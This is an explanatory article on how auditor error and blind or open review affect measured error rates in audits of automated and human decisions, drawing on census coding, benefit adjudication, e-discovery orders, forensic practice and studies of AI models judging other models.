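# Auditor error and blind adjudication in audits of automated decisions

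## What an audit measures when the auditor can be wrong

Automated systems make many routine decisions that clerks used to make, such as whether to take down a post, which occupation code fits a census answer, or whether a household qualifies for a benefit. To find out how often its system is wrong, an organisation usually draws a random sample of the decisions, the audit sample, and has an auditor re-examine each one. The auditor may be a person or another AI system. It gives each decision an audit label, either "correct" or "wrong". A decision labelled "wrong" is a finding, whether or not it really is wrong.

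The organisation then divides the number of findings by the number of audited decisions to get the measured error rate. It wants to know the true error rate, the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. The two rates would be equal if auditors never made mistakes, and many audits assume they never do. George Minton objected to the same assumption about inspectors in a 1969 article on data processing in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

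Deciding whether a decision is really wrong requires a standard. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) gives the example of a dentist who writes "brain surgeon" as their occupation on a questionnaire. The coder, the clerk who turns written answers into category numbers, is correct to enter the number for brain surgeon, because the coder's job is to classify what the form contains. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, similarly treats a content removal as wrong if it breaks the platform's own policy, applied to the same evidence. In both settings, the true error rate is relative to a rulebook and the information available.

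Counting a system's actions cannot replace an audit, because someone has to judge individual decisions to find out how often they are wrong. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines Meta's published figures on adult nudity. In late 2024, enforcement actions roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that wrongful removals increased, but their rate can't be calculated from these figures because many people whose posts Meta wrongly removes never appeal.

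The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. TikTok (2025) gave an accuracy of 99.2% for its moderation systems in the first half of 2025. For the second half, Social Media Today quoted the company as saying that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct". Because the wording differs, the two figures may not measure the same thing. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define "accuracy", so a platform could compute it from a re-examined sample or from the share of decisions that nobody overturned on complaint. If the 97.6% came from an audit, the measured error rate is 2.4%, and how close that is to the true rate depends on the people or programs that confirmed the decisions.

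### The measured-rate equation

An auditor can miss a wrong decision or flag a correct one, and two rates describe how often each happens. The detection rate (sensitivity) is the share of truly wrong decisions that the auditor labels wrong. The false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) is the share of truly correct decisions that the auditor labels wrong. The two rates have different denominators, and most of what follows depends on how unequal those denominators are.

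Findings come from two places. Truly wrong decisions make up a share of the sample equal to the true error rate, and the auditor flags a fraction of them equal to the detection rate. The remaining decisions are correct, and the auditor flags a fraction of those equal to the false-alarm rate. Adding the two gives:

measured error rate = detection rate × true error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true error rate)

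The same equation appears in work on AI systems that grade other AI systems, usually written for the share of correct answers instead of errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that the raw rate estimates how often the judge gives a certain verdict, not how often that verdict is true. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, write the equation for human auditors and warn that even small human error rates can bias the result. Given good estimates of the two auditor rates, one can also invert the equation to correct the measured rate.

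Suppose a system decides yes/no cases and gets 2% of them wrong. An auditor decides each case afresh, is right 95% of the time whether or not the system was right, and records a finding whenever the two disagree. The auditor then flags 95% of the system's wrong decisions (the detection rate) and 5% of its correct ones (the false-alarm rate). Per 1,000 decisions, the auditor records 19 findings among the 20 wrong decisions and 49 among the 980 correct ones. The measured error rate is therefore 6.8%, more than three times the true rate, and 72% of the findings are the auditor's mistakes.

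An auditor who misjudges 5% of correct decisions and 5% of incorrect ones would report errors in 5% of a flawless system's decisions. The audit would also understate improvements in the system. If developers halved the true error rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate would fall only from 6.8% to 5.9%.

### One system, two auditors

Suppose two auditors examine the same sample of 1,000 decisions, 20 of which are truly wrong. One uses blind review, deciding each case without seeing the system's decision, and someone compares the two answers afterwards. The other uses open review, seeing the system's decision and judging whether it is right. For illustration, assume the blind auditor catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct decisions, while the open auditor, who tends to go along with the system's answer, catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.2%.

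| | Blind auditor | Open auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong decisions labelled wrong | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Truly correct decisions labelled wrong | about 10 of 980 | about 2 of 980 |
| Findings | about 26 | about 12 |
| Measured error rate | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| True error rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The true error rate lies between the two measured rates. The blind auditor overstates it because they make about 10 false alarms and only 4 misses, while the open auditor understates it because they make 10 misses and only 2 false alarms. Subtracting the true rate from both sides of the equation shows that, in general, the bias equals the false alarms minus the misses, each as a share of all audited decisions.

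Nothing guarantees that a blind audit errs upwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the direction changes. Translated from accuracy into error rates, the measured rate is too high when the true rate lies below

false-alarm rate ÷ (false-alarm rate + miss rate)

and too low when it lies above, where the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. For the blind auditor the crossover comes at 4.8%. The same auditor, set to check a much worse system that errs in 10% of cases, would measure 8.9% and understate the problem. For the open auditor the crossover comes at 0.4%, so open review at these rates understates the errors of nearly any system. The 95% auditor has a crossover at 50%. Exactly at the crossover the mistakes cancel and an imperfect auditor gives the right rate, but nobody could know that without already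 knowing the true rate.

The same measured error rate can reflect different true rates, depending on the auditor. A measured 2.4%, which TikTok's 97.6% would imply, could come from the invented blind auditor checking a system with a true error rate of 1.8%, or from the open auditor checking one with a true rate of 4.4%.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well an auditor catches errors when most decisions are correct. In the invented sample, 98.6% of the blind auditor's labels are right, compared with 98.8% of the open auditor's, even though the open auditor misses half the errors. Someone who labelled every decision correct without reading it would score 98%. An experiment by Choi and colleagues shows the same problem with real AI auditors. They had language models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test, for which they had an answer key. Claude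 Sonnet 5 gave the right label to 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but accepting every answer would have scored 80.5%, because GPT-5.5 had answered that share of the questions correctly. On questions with images, GPT-5.5 as auditor accepted 84.4% of correct answers and 40.2% of wrong ones. Its detection rate was therefore 59.8%, between those of the blind and the open auditor, and its false-alarm rate was 15.6%, many times higher than either of theirs.

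### Why false alarms dominate when errors are rare

In a sample with 20 wrong decisions and 980 correct ones, the auditor has 49 chances to raise a false alarm for every chance to miss an error. Raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point therefore adds 9.8 findings on average, while lowering the detection rate by one point removes only 0.2. This imbalance grows as the system improves, so an auditor whose labels were accurate enough for a poor system may be useless for a good one.

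Swedish labour statistics provide a real example. Statistics Sweden wanted to know how many workers moved between occupations. People did all the coding, so a change in the code could mean that a worker had moved or that a coder had erred. Lyberg reports a 1965 study of the country's Labour Force Survey in which only 40% of the apparent changes between major occupation groups were real, and 46% of those between major industry groups. Coding errors produced the rest, and for some categories they inflated the estimate by 100 to 200%. The study concerned job changes rather than wrong decisions, but the same arithmetic applies to both. When a fairly rare event is measured by comparing two fallible readings, disagreements caused by error can outnumber those caused by the event.

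### Slips, systematic mistakes and shared mistakes

The two auditor rates summarise how often mistakes happen but not what causes them, and the cause determines whether anyone is likely to notice them.

Some auditor errors are random slips. The auditor misreads a line or presses the wrong key, and might well get the same case right tomorrow. In the evaluation of the 1965 Swedish census, three coders coded the same material twice, three weeks apart, and Lyberg mentions instances in which a single coder's two attempts differed on more than 10% of cases. He also notes that such errors partly cancel in a statistical table, since a carpenter coded as a painter may offset a painter coded as a carpenter. But random slips can still bias an audit. Even if every auditor error in the 95% example were a slip, the measured error rate would be more than three times too high, because the auditor reviews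 many more correct decisions than wrong ones and so has more chances to mark a correct decision as wrong.

An auditor who makes a systematic mistake repeats it in similar cases. Suppose an auditor of benefit decisions believes that a certain allowance counts as income when the rules exempt it. The auditor will flag every correct decision that depends on the allowance, and will do so again on a second reading, so consistency is not evidence of accuracy. The average false-alarm rate may look low even when nearly all the false alarms fall on one type of claimant, and it will change when the mix of cases changes.

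If the auditor and the system misread a rule in the same way, they agree, and the auditor marks the wrong decision "correct". Some shared errors happen by chance, because in yes/no cases an auditor who errs on a case that the system got wrong must give the system's answer. Shared errors are far more frequent when they have a common cause. Suppose that 8 of the 20 wrong decisions in the invented sample stem from a rule that the auditor misreads in the same way as the system. An auditor who catches 95% of the other 12 detects 57% of all 20. Agarwal and colleagues consider this an ongoing danger in content moderation, because the people who measure a platform's automated system share its rulebook, training and tooling. They give no data on the size of the effect.

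*Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) tested a program that identifies whether a teacher or a student is speaking. The study scored the program against existing transcripts, then had a person relabel 4,998 short clips. Where the program and the transcript disagreed, the transcript was often wrong, and about two thirds of the errors counted against the program in recognising the teacher were not the program's. The clips on which the two agreed are more worrying, because an audit that looked only at disagreements would have missed the errors in them. When both labelled the speaker as a teacher, the annotator found the transcript wrong 3.5% of the time, but when both labelled the speaker as a student, the figure was 56.5%. Only one annotator did the relabelling, and that person's error rate is unknown.

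Using an AI auditor that learned from the same material risks the same problem. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of 400,000 scanned documents with category labels. Many of the labels are wrong in a consistent direction because nobody had specified where one category ends and the next begins. A common automated check trains a model on the labels and flags those to which the model assigns a low probability. In this case, the model learned the faulty convention and assigned high probabilities to the wrong labels. The researchers concluded that only human review could establish the error rate.

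### Why a larger sample does not help

Organisations usually report an audit result with a confidence interval, which allows for chance in which decisions were sampled. With 1,000 decisions, the blind auditor's 2.6% has a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 3.6%, which includes the true 2%. With 100,000 decisions and the same auditor, the interval shrinks to between 2.5% and 2.7% and excludes the true figure. The open auditor's interval shrinks to between 1.1% and 1.3%, so both organisations would be very confident in a wrong figure. Auditing every decision the system had ever made would eliminate the sampling error but leave all of the bias.

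PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US board that oversees auditors of public companies, distinguishes sampling risk, which falls as the sample grows, from nonsampling risk, which covers everything else, including an auditor's failure to recognise a misstatement. A procedure that fails in this way would be "ineffective even if he were to examine all items". According to the standard, good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible, which seems optimistic for decisions that call for judgment. To evaluate the 1970 Swedish census, Statistics Sweden used expert coders to set the "true" codes. When five of them coded the same material twice, Lyberg found that each coder's own codes varied considerably, and called this variation disturbing. In *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of speech on Tamil telephone calls, a listener checked the labels on 197 clips, and three of the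 listener's own verdicts (about 1.5%) proved wrong on a second hearing. A false-alarm rate of 1.5% would produce about 15 false findings per 1,000 decisions, compared with 20 real errors in the invented sample.

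## What the auditor is asked and what the auditor is shown

Two careful people can also reach different conclusions without either being wrong. Lyberg notes that some written census answers fit more than one code number, depending on how the coder interprets them. If the system enters one acceptable code and the auditor would have entered another, whether this counts as an error depends on what the organisation asked the auditor to do.

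The organisation can ask the auditor for a fresh decision on the case. The auditor then works out the right answer, and any difference from the system's answer becomes a finding. Or the organisation can ask whether the system's decision was defensible, meaning that a competent person applying the rules to the same evidence could have reached it. An auditor asked about defensibility can prefer another answer and still label the decision "correct".

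What the auditor is shown is a separate choice from what the auditor is asked. An auditor can make a fresh decision even with the system's answer on the screen. People often confuse the two choices because a blind auditor always makes a fresh decision, and many open reviewers are asked, in some form, whether the system's decision was defensible. A blind auditor can't answer that question, because nobody can judge whether a decision was reasonable without knowing what it was. An organisation that wants blind auditors therefore has to ask for fresh decisions and deal with cases that have several acceptable answers.

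### Cases with several acceptable answers

Suppose an automated system codes 1,000 answers. For 900 of them only one code is acceptable, and the system gets 20 of these wrong. For the other 100, two codes are equally acceptable, and the system always enters one of the two. To exclude auditor error, suppose also that the auditor never enters an unacceptable code and chooses between two acceptable ones at random, with equal probability. If the auditor is asked whether each of the system's decisions was defensible, they record 20 findings, a measured error rate of 2%. If they are asked to code each answer afresh, they disagree with the system on those 20 answers and on about 50 of the ambiguous ones, a measured error rate of about 7%.

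The gap depends both on how often two codes are acceptable and on which one the system and the auditor each tend to choose. It disappears if they always choose the same code, and the fresh-decision rate rises to 12% if they always choose different ones. For an organisation that accepts either code, the extra findings are false alarms, even though the auditor did nothing wrong.

The share of ambiguous cases varies a good deal between tasks. Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* describes how people assigned medical codes to death records at the US National Center for Health Statistics. An earlier study there had found that a medical description led to a single code 98% of the time. The other 2% matters because the coders' average error rate in the early 1980s was only about 3%. If coder and checker chose different acceptable codes in half of the ambiguous cases, these disagreements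 would make up about a third of the measured errors.

Industry codes are much less clear-cut. Statistics Sweden had three especially skilled coders independently code a sample from the 1965 census, and in one subsample all three chose the same industry code for only 475 of 553 cases (86%). Lyberg took the majority's code as the true one and found that the original human coders had departed from it 14.6% of the time. Under this rule, a coder is counted as wrong even if one of the three skilled coders chose the same code, which Lyberg calls a dubious procedure. The original study therefore graded the disagreements as "very serious" if all three skilled coders agreed on a different code, "serious" if they split two to one and neither side chose the original code, and "less serious" if the minority chose the original code.

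Leaving out the "less serious" disagreements comes close to a blind check of whether a code is defensible, because a code passes if any of three skilled reviewers would have entered it, and none of them needs to see the code being checked. But this method takes three reviews per case, and it still counts an acceptable code as an error if none of the three reviewers thought of it.

### Standards of review in benefit decisions

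Agencies that decide benefit claims face the same choice when they check their own staff. *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (Daniel Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray, The Regulatory Review, 2022) treats the reviewers' standard as something each agency has to design, including whether reviewers should consider how a decision would fare on appeal. Two US agencies, both reviewing decisions originally made by people, made quite different choices.

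The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears veterans' appeals of decisions on their benefit claims. Its attorneys check a random sample of its judges' draft decisions, with the drafts in front of them. Curda (2023) explains in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony for Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that the attorneys look only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' discretion. A majority of the reviewing attorneys, as well as their chief, must agree that there is an error. In fiscal year 2022 they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the Board's newer appeals procedure, so the Board reported an accuracy of 91.9%.

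Yet over three fiscal years the court above the Board sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed to it. The two figures are compatible because veterans who are content with a decision don't appeal, so the court sees a selected group. The court also often returns a case without deciding whether the veteran should have won, because the Board didn't explain its findings adequately.

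A defensibility standard can be stricter than a fresh decision. The Board's reviewers record procedural errors that may not have affected the result, and a fresh decision that reached the same result would miss them. In 2002 GAO criticised the Board for counting faults of format that would not have led the court to reverse or return a decision. Without them, accuracy in fiscal year 2001 would have been 92%, higher than the Board had reported for the same decisions. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) studied more than a decade of the Board's reviews and concluded that meeting the accuracy measure was at odds with correcting errors. The Board adopted a written procedure for the calculation in December 2024. GAO records that the Board now calls the result a "quality assurance rate", which is a better name because the figure is the share of drafts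 in which nobody found an undebatable error.

*The Bellmon Report*, published by the Social Security Administration in 1982, describes how the agency asked two of its units to make fresh decisions on disability claims from a sample of 3,600 that its judges had already decided. The units did not know the judges' decisions. The judges had allowed 64% of the claims. The Appeals Council, applying the judges' own standards, would have allowed 48%. The Office of Assessment, applying the detailed instructions that bind the state agencies where claims begin, would have allowed 13%.

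The published breakdown implies that the Appeals Council's result differed from the judge's about 31% of the time, and the Office of Assessment's about 54% of the time. The judges' measured error rate therefore depended heavily on whose rulebook the auditors used. Even the 31% figure does not measure how many decisions were indefensible, because disability claims call for judgment and the Council might have accepted many of the judges' decisions as reasonable if the agency had asked it to. Comparing only results also concealed some disagreement, since when the Council and a judge both allowed or both denied a claim, they agreed on the grounds much less often.

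### What an organisation can withhold

The system's decision is the obvious thing to hide from an auditor, but several other items can also influence the verdict in different ways.

| Item withheld | What withholding it prevents |
|---|---|
| The system's decision | Anchoring, the pull of an answer seen beforehand on the auditor's own judgment |
| The system's confidence score | Waving through high-scoring decisions and hunting for faults in low-scoring ones |
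| The system's explanation | Judging how well the argument reads, or looking only at the evidence it mentions |
| The reason for sampling | Expecting an error because somebody complained about the decision |
| The outcome | Hindsight, or judging a decision by later events that the system could not have known |
| Whether a machine or a person decided | Automation bias (accepting a machine's output in place of one's own checking), or treating machines more harshly than colleagues |
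| An earlier auditor's verdict | Agreeing out of deference, so that a second review adds little to the first |

Hiding one item from the auditor is often useless unless the organisation also hides others that reveal it. An explanation usually states the decision, and a fraud score of 0.97 practically reveals it. If only refused claimants can appeal, an auditor who knows that a case came from an appeal also knows that the system refused the claim.

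The Social Security Administration had its Appeals Council review 2,183 of the 3,600 cases, mainly those in which the Office of Assessment had disagreed with the judge. To stop the Council from inferring why it had received a case, the agency mixed in 300 cases in which the two had agreed. But about 86% of the cases were still disputed, and the published breakdown implies that in nearly every dispute the judge had allowed the claim and the Office had denied it. A Council member who knew how the agency had selected the cases could have guessed, usually correctly, that the judge had allowed the claim. A more even mix would have made that guess less reliable.

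Some items are evidence as well as a source of bias. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) recommends withholding information from forensic examiners if their task doesn't require it, and showing them information that is both biasing and necessary as late as possible. In an audit, the reason for sampling and the identity of the decision-maker are normally irrelevant to whether the decision was right, so withholding them loses no evidence. An explanation is harder to classify, because it may point to a document that the auditor would otherwise overlook.

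### Verification in survey coding

Statistical agencies developed two procedures for checking human coders, which Lyberg calls dependent and independent verification. In dependent verification, a production coder assigns a code, and a verifier looks at it and keeps or replaces it. In independent verification, one or more other coders also code the same answer, without knowing what anyone else entered. Someone then compares the codes and applies a decision rule, for example that the majority's code wins. If an automated system takes the production coder's place, dependent verification becomes open review and independent verification becomes blind review.

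Keeping coders independent of each other was awkward when they worked on paper. Lyberg lists three ways to do it. An office could mask each code on the form before the next coder saw it, which was clumsy and rare, or it could copy the forms, which was expensive. The third way, which he preferred, was to have coders write on separate forms that a computer could match. Software now makes it easy to hide a field, but making a fresh decision still takes longer than glancing at someone else's. Statistics Sweden did not use independent verification throughout its 1970 census because of the cost.

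Dependent and independent verifiers are given different tasks as well as different information. A dependent verifier approves or rejects a code, while an independent verifier has to produce one. Lyberg and Harris both report that dependent verifiers let many wrong codes stand, but comparing the two procedures can't show whether this happens because they see the code or because they only have to approve it. To find out, an agency would need a third group of verifiers who see the code but still have to work out and enter their own.

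### Blind validation in two court cases

US courts have required blind review in orders about legal documents. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that are responsive to the other side's requests, and it may use software to exclude much of a large collection unread. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*, an article from an association of e-discovery specialists, describes one such case, in which buyers accused the largest US poultry producers of conspiring to restrict the supply of chicken. The dispute involved nearly 30 defendants and almost a decade of conduct. The magistrate judge's order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018) required each party to test its own review once it believed it had found substantially all the responsive documents.

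A party that used software had to draw 3,000 documents at random:

- 500 that the review had identified as responsive
- 500 that a person had read and marked non-responsive
- 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review

A party that relied on people alone drew 500 documents from the responsive pile and 2,500 from the non-responsive one. In either case, the party mixed the documents, and a lawyer who knew the subject marked each one as responsive or not. Under the order, this expert "shall not be provided with any information concerning the Subcollection or Subsample" that a document came from, or its earlier coding. The expert therefore wasn't told the original decision, whether a person or a program made it, or why the document was in the sample. The party waited until the expert finished to prepare a table listing each document's origin beside the expert's verdict.

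The parties used the verdicts to estimate recall, the share of all responsive documents that the review had found. For each pile, they multiplied the proportion that the expert marked responsive by the size of the pile. Because the excluded pile can be enormous, even a small false-alarm rate can distort the estimate substantially. Suppose a review found 45,000 responsive documents, and the million documents that the software excluded contained another 5,000. True recall is 90%. If the expert wrongly marks 1% of the non-responsive documents in the excluded pile as responsive, the estimate falls to about 75%.

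Under Gilbert's order, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the number is not decisive. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or only marginal. The expert therefore makes the blind decision first, and an open discussion of how much each miss matters follows.

*In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), an order from another court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, reused the protocol with almost the same wording on blindness. This version has only two piles, with 300 documents sampled from the responsive one and up to 2,500 from the non-responsive one. The change made two requirements conflict. The party must finish reviewing the 300 before it sets the size of the other sample, so that it can keep the margin of error within three percentage points if possible. But it must also mix the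 two samples before the expert reviews them. An expert who reads the 300 separately could work out that they all came from the responsive pile. The party could avoid this by mixing them with a first batch from the other pile and drawing more later if necessary.

Both orders allow the expert to be a lawyer who took part in the original review. Even when a document's original code is hidden, such a lawyer may remember the document or share the misreading that led to that code.

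### Recording a verdict before the reveal

An auditor who never sees the system's decision can't use it to catch their own mistakes, such as a skipped page. Forensic scientists use a procedure called sequential unmasking, which delays information instead of withholding it. A fingerprint examiner has to compare a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print, but seeing the print first may influence how they read a smudged mark. The examiner therefore analyses and documents the mark before seeing the print.

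The original version let examiners revise their analysis afterwards without limit if they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. In their stricter version, linear sequential unmasking, examiners also record how confident they are in the initial analysis, and the laboratory limits later changes. It could cap the number of changes, or allow additions but not deletions. It could also let examiners revise tentative judgments freely, but forbid changes to confident ones or require a colleague's blind review first. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study in which a mistaken identification involved substantive revisions after the examiner had seen the reference print. That is a reason for concern, but they did not test whether their limits reduce errors. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical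 tool for information management in forensic decisions*, have since turned an expanded version of the method into a worksheet for casework.

The same sequence would suit many audits. The auditor decides the case and records a confidence level, the software locks the entry and reveals the system's decision, and the auditor then judges whether that decision was defensible. One sample would yield an error rate for each question. The organisation would need to calculate the fresh-decision rate from the locked entries, and it should collect the defensibility verdict for every case, because re-examining only the mismatches introduces its own bias. Audits are simpler than fingerprint comparisons in one respect, because the auditor can decide the case without the system's decision, but a fingerprint examiner can't make a comparison without the suspect's print.

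### Where blinding fails

Sometimes the rest of the file reveals the decision. A benefit file may contain a refusal letter or a record of payments. Staff can remove these, but they may remove evidence too. The Social Security Administration's study gives some idea of how much that can matter. Staff took a subsample of files, removed all information about the claimant's appearance at the hearing, and gave the files to other judges. The original judges had allowed more than 60% of the claims, and the new judges allowed 46%. When staff also removed the evidence added after the state agency's final decision, the figure fell to 31%.

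The agency removed this material deliberately, to learn how much hearings and new evidence affected the result. An organisation that removes material from its files to blind its auditors could accidentally cause the same kind of shift, and would then count it as system error. The result also casts some doubt on the Appeals Council's disagreements with the judges. The Council never met the claimants, and the 48% of claims it would have allowed is close to the 46% that judges allowed without the hearing information. Some of the decisions that looked like judges' errors may therefore have rested on information the Council lacked.

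Nobody can remove the revealing material if it is what the auditor must examine. Dror and colleagues give the example of handwriting and voice samples, where the examiner can't avoid the meaning of the words.

Generated text poses the same difficulty more generally. An auditor has to read a system's summary, translation or reply to a customer in order to judge it. Writing a fresh version helps little, because two good summaries of the same document will differ in nearly every sentence, and someone would still have to read both and decide whether the differences matter. The auditor therefore sees the system's answer and judges whether it is defensible. The veterans' board's attorneys do the same when they check drafts written by people. A Social Security Administration program also checks existing drafts, and according to The Regulatory Review it can flag more than 30 types of possible error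 in draft decisions.

The organisation can still hide the source of the text by putting machine-written and human-written texts in the same layout, mixing them, and removing the model's name and any earlier verdict. This guards against both deference to machines and prejudice against them, as long as the style doesn't reveal whether a person or a machine wrote the text. It doesn't reduce anchoring, because the auditor sees the system's reading of the document before settling on their own.

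Part of such an audit can stay blind if the text makes claims that the auditor can check separately. For instance, before opening a contract summary, the auditor could read the contract and write down the expiry date and the penalties for late delivery. Comparing these notes with the summary would catch errors and omissions on those points. Tone, emphasis and anything the auditor did not list would still need open review.

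## How a visible decision changes the auditor's judgment

Auditors who can see a decision tend to agree with it more often than auditors who can't. The reason matters because open review, in which auditors see the decision, is unavoidable for most generated text and often cheaper elsewhere. Psychologists have several explanations, and a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

### Anchoring, automation bias and other influences

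Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen value on a later judgment, and even an arbitrary number can cause it. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65, as Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. In an audit, the anchor is the system's answer, which, unlike the number on the wheel, usually carries information, so moving towards it isn't always a mistake.

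Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It depends on the auditor thinking that a machine produced the answer, whereas an anchor can pull the auditor's judgment toward it whatever its source. If auditors accept an answer more readily when the screen attributes it to an AI than when it attributes the same answer to a colleague, the difference is automation bias.

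Confirmation bias means favouring information that fits an existing belief and disregarding the rest. An auditor who assumes a benefit refusal was right may search the file for grounds to refuse and stop at the first one. An auditor who expects an error, perhaps because the claimant complained, may search just as selectively for grounds to overturn it.

An auditor can favor one label to save effort, even with no opinion about the decision. If one label takes a click and the other requires a written explanation, a tired auditor has a reason to prefer the first.

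Some people distrust a decision because a machine made it, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed humans overall.

| Influence | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the system's answer | Falls | Falls | Hiding the answer until the auditor has recorded their own |
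| Automation bias | Falls | Falls | Hiding that a machine decided |
| Confirmation bias, expecting a correct decision | Falls | Falls | Withholding whatever created the expectation |
| Confirmation bias, expecting an error | Rises | Rises | Withholding whatever created the expectation |
| Saving effort, when "wrong" takes more work | Falls | Falls | Making both labels equally laborious |
| Algorithm aversion | Rises | Rises | Hiding that a machine decided |

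The two rates move together in every row because these influences mainly change how readily an auditor says "wrong". An auditor who became better at telling wrong decisions from correct ones would catch more errors and raise fewer false alarms. If an organisation's measured error rate drops after it switches to open review, its auditors may be missing more errors, raising fewer false alarms, or both. The organisation can only find out which by checking the auditors' judgments on cases with known answers.

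### Why verifiers accept what is already there

Survey researchers studied this problem in dependent verification, their form of open review. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which coders who checked existing codes missed at least 50% of the errors. Field workers who updated a list of housing units added only 81% of the units missing from it. People traditionally do both jobs, so deference to machines is unlikely to be the main explanation. According to the paper, independent verifiers find more of the errors but also make mistakes.

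Drawing on social psychology, they set out four principles to explain why a verifier accepts what is already there. Beck and colleagues later applied the principles to people who check AI output:

1. People try to keep their mental effort low, so they may accept a suggestion without examining it thoroughly.
2. People rely on rules of thumb instead of assessing each case. A verifier who finds the first few answers correct may treat the rest as probably correct.
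3. Liking, familiarity or trust in a source can override reasoning about the case itself.
4. People expect logic rather than randomness. A verifier who meets an odd answer may assume that there was a reason for it.

The fourth principle could matter a good deal with automated systems. An auditor who can't see how a system reached a strange answer may assume that it used data missing from the file, when in fact the system made a mistake.

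*Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing*, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, reports a field experiment in which researchers gave workers an initial housing list to update. The workers tended not to add missing units or delete units that did not belong, as confirmation bias would predict. But leaving a list unchanged is also the least work, so the result fits the first principle as well.

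### An experiment on checking AI-extracted figures

Beck and colleagues derived hypotheses from the first three principles and tested them on 2,784 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a proposed figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions. A typical screen read: "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" The researchers had actually chosen the figures by hand, imitating errors that language models had made on similar tables. Experts had already established the right answers.

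The researchers randomly varied three features of the task:

- Some participants had to type the correct figure whenever they labelled one wrong, while the others only had to label it.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of them came with wrong figures and three with correct ones.

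Participants who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%). With four wrong figures and three correct ones, accuracy could rise only if the false-alarm rate fell by at least a third more than the detection rate did. The evidence for the accuracy gain is weak, because the gain disappeared in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The reductions in corrections and false alarms remained.

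The typing requirement made people more reluctant to say "wrong" but had little effect on how many labels they got right. An audit form that requires written reasons for every finding, but none for a "correct" label, could easily have the same effect. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and a separate group correct the flagged ones.

Neither of the other two features made a meaningful difference. Participants who began with three wrong figures were no more careful afterwards, which counts against the idea that first impressions set the level of trust, at least in such a short task. The bonus did not improve accuracy either, perhaps because it was too small or too hard to win, or because people were already doing their best at a difficult task.

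Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic characteristics did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with favourable views missed more errors than sceptics did. Sceptics also marked more correct figures as wrong, but they were more accurate overall. The participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views. The researchers warn that AI developers who evaluate their own kind of system may overlook errors because they view AI favourably.

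The evidence doesn't establish that sceptics make better auditors, because the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random and more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which gave suspicious participants an advantage. Suppose scepticism raises the detection rate by five percentage points and the false-alarm rate by three. With four wrong figures and three correct ones, accuracy improves. In an audit sample of 1,000 decisions with 20 errors, the same change catches one more error and raises about 29 more false alarms.

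The type of error affected detection much more than anything the researchers varied between groups. Participants caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the accounting rules, although a summary of the rules appeared on every screen. One correct figure depended on the distinction between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants labelled it correctly. A single detection rate can therefore hide that an auditor catches most slips but few errors of interpretation.

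Beck and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that every group in the experiment saw suggestions. The study therefore does not measure the effect of blinding. People who had never seen the proposed figures might have misunderstood the accounting rules just as often, so anchoring may have little to do with the 31%. The experiment also can't isolate automation bias, because every screen attributed the figure to an AI.

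### Labels made by editing a system's output

To measure the effect of a visible answer, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't see it. Some of the clearest comparisons come from language research, where people often create reference labels by correcting a program's output instead of labeling from scratch. If researchers then use those labels to score the same program, they are running an open review, because the labelers saw the program's answers before deciding on their own.

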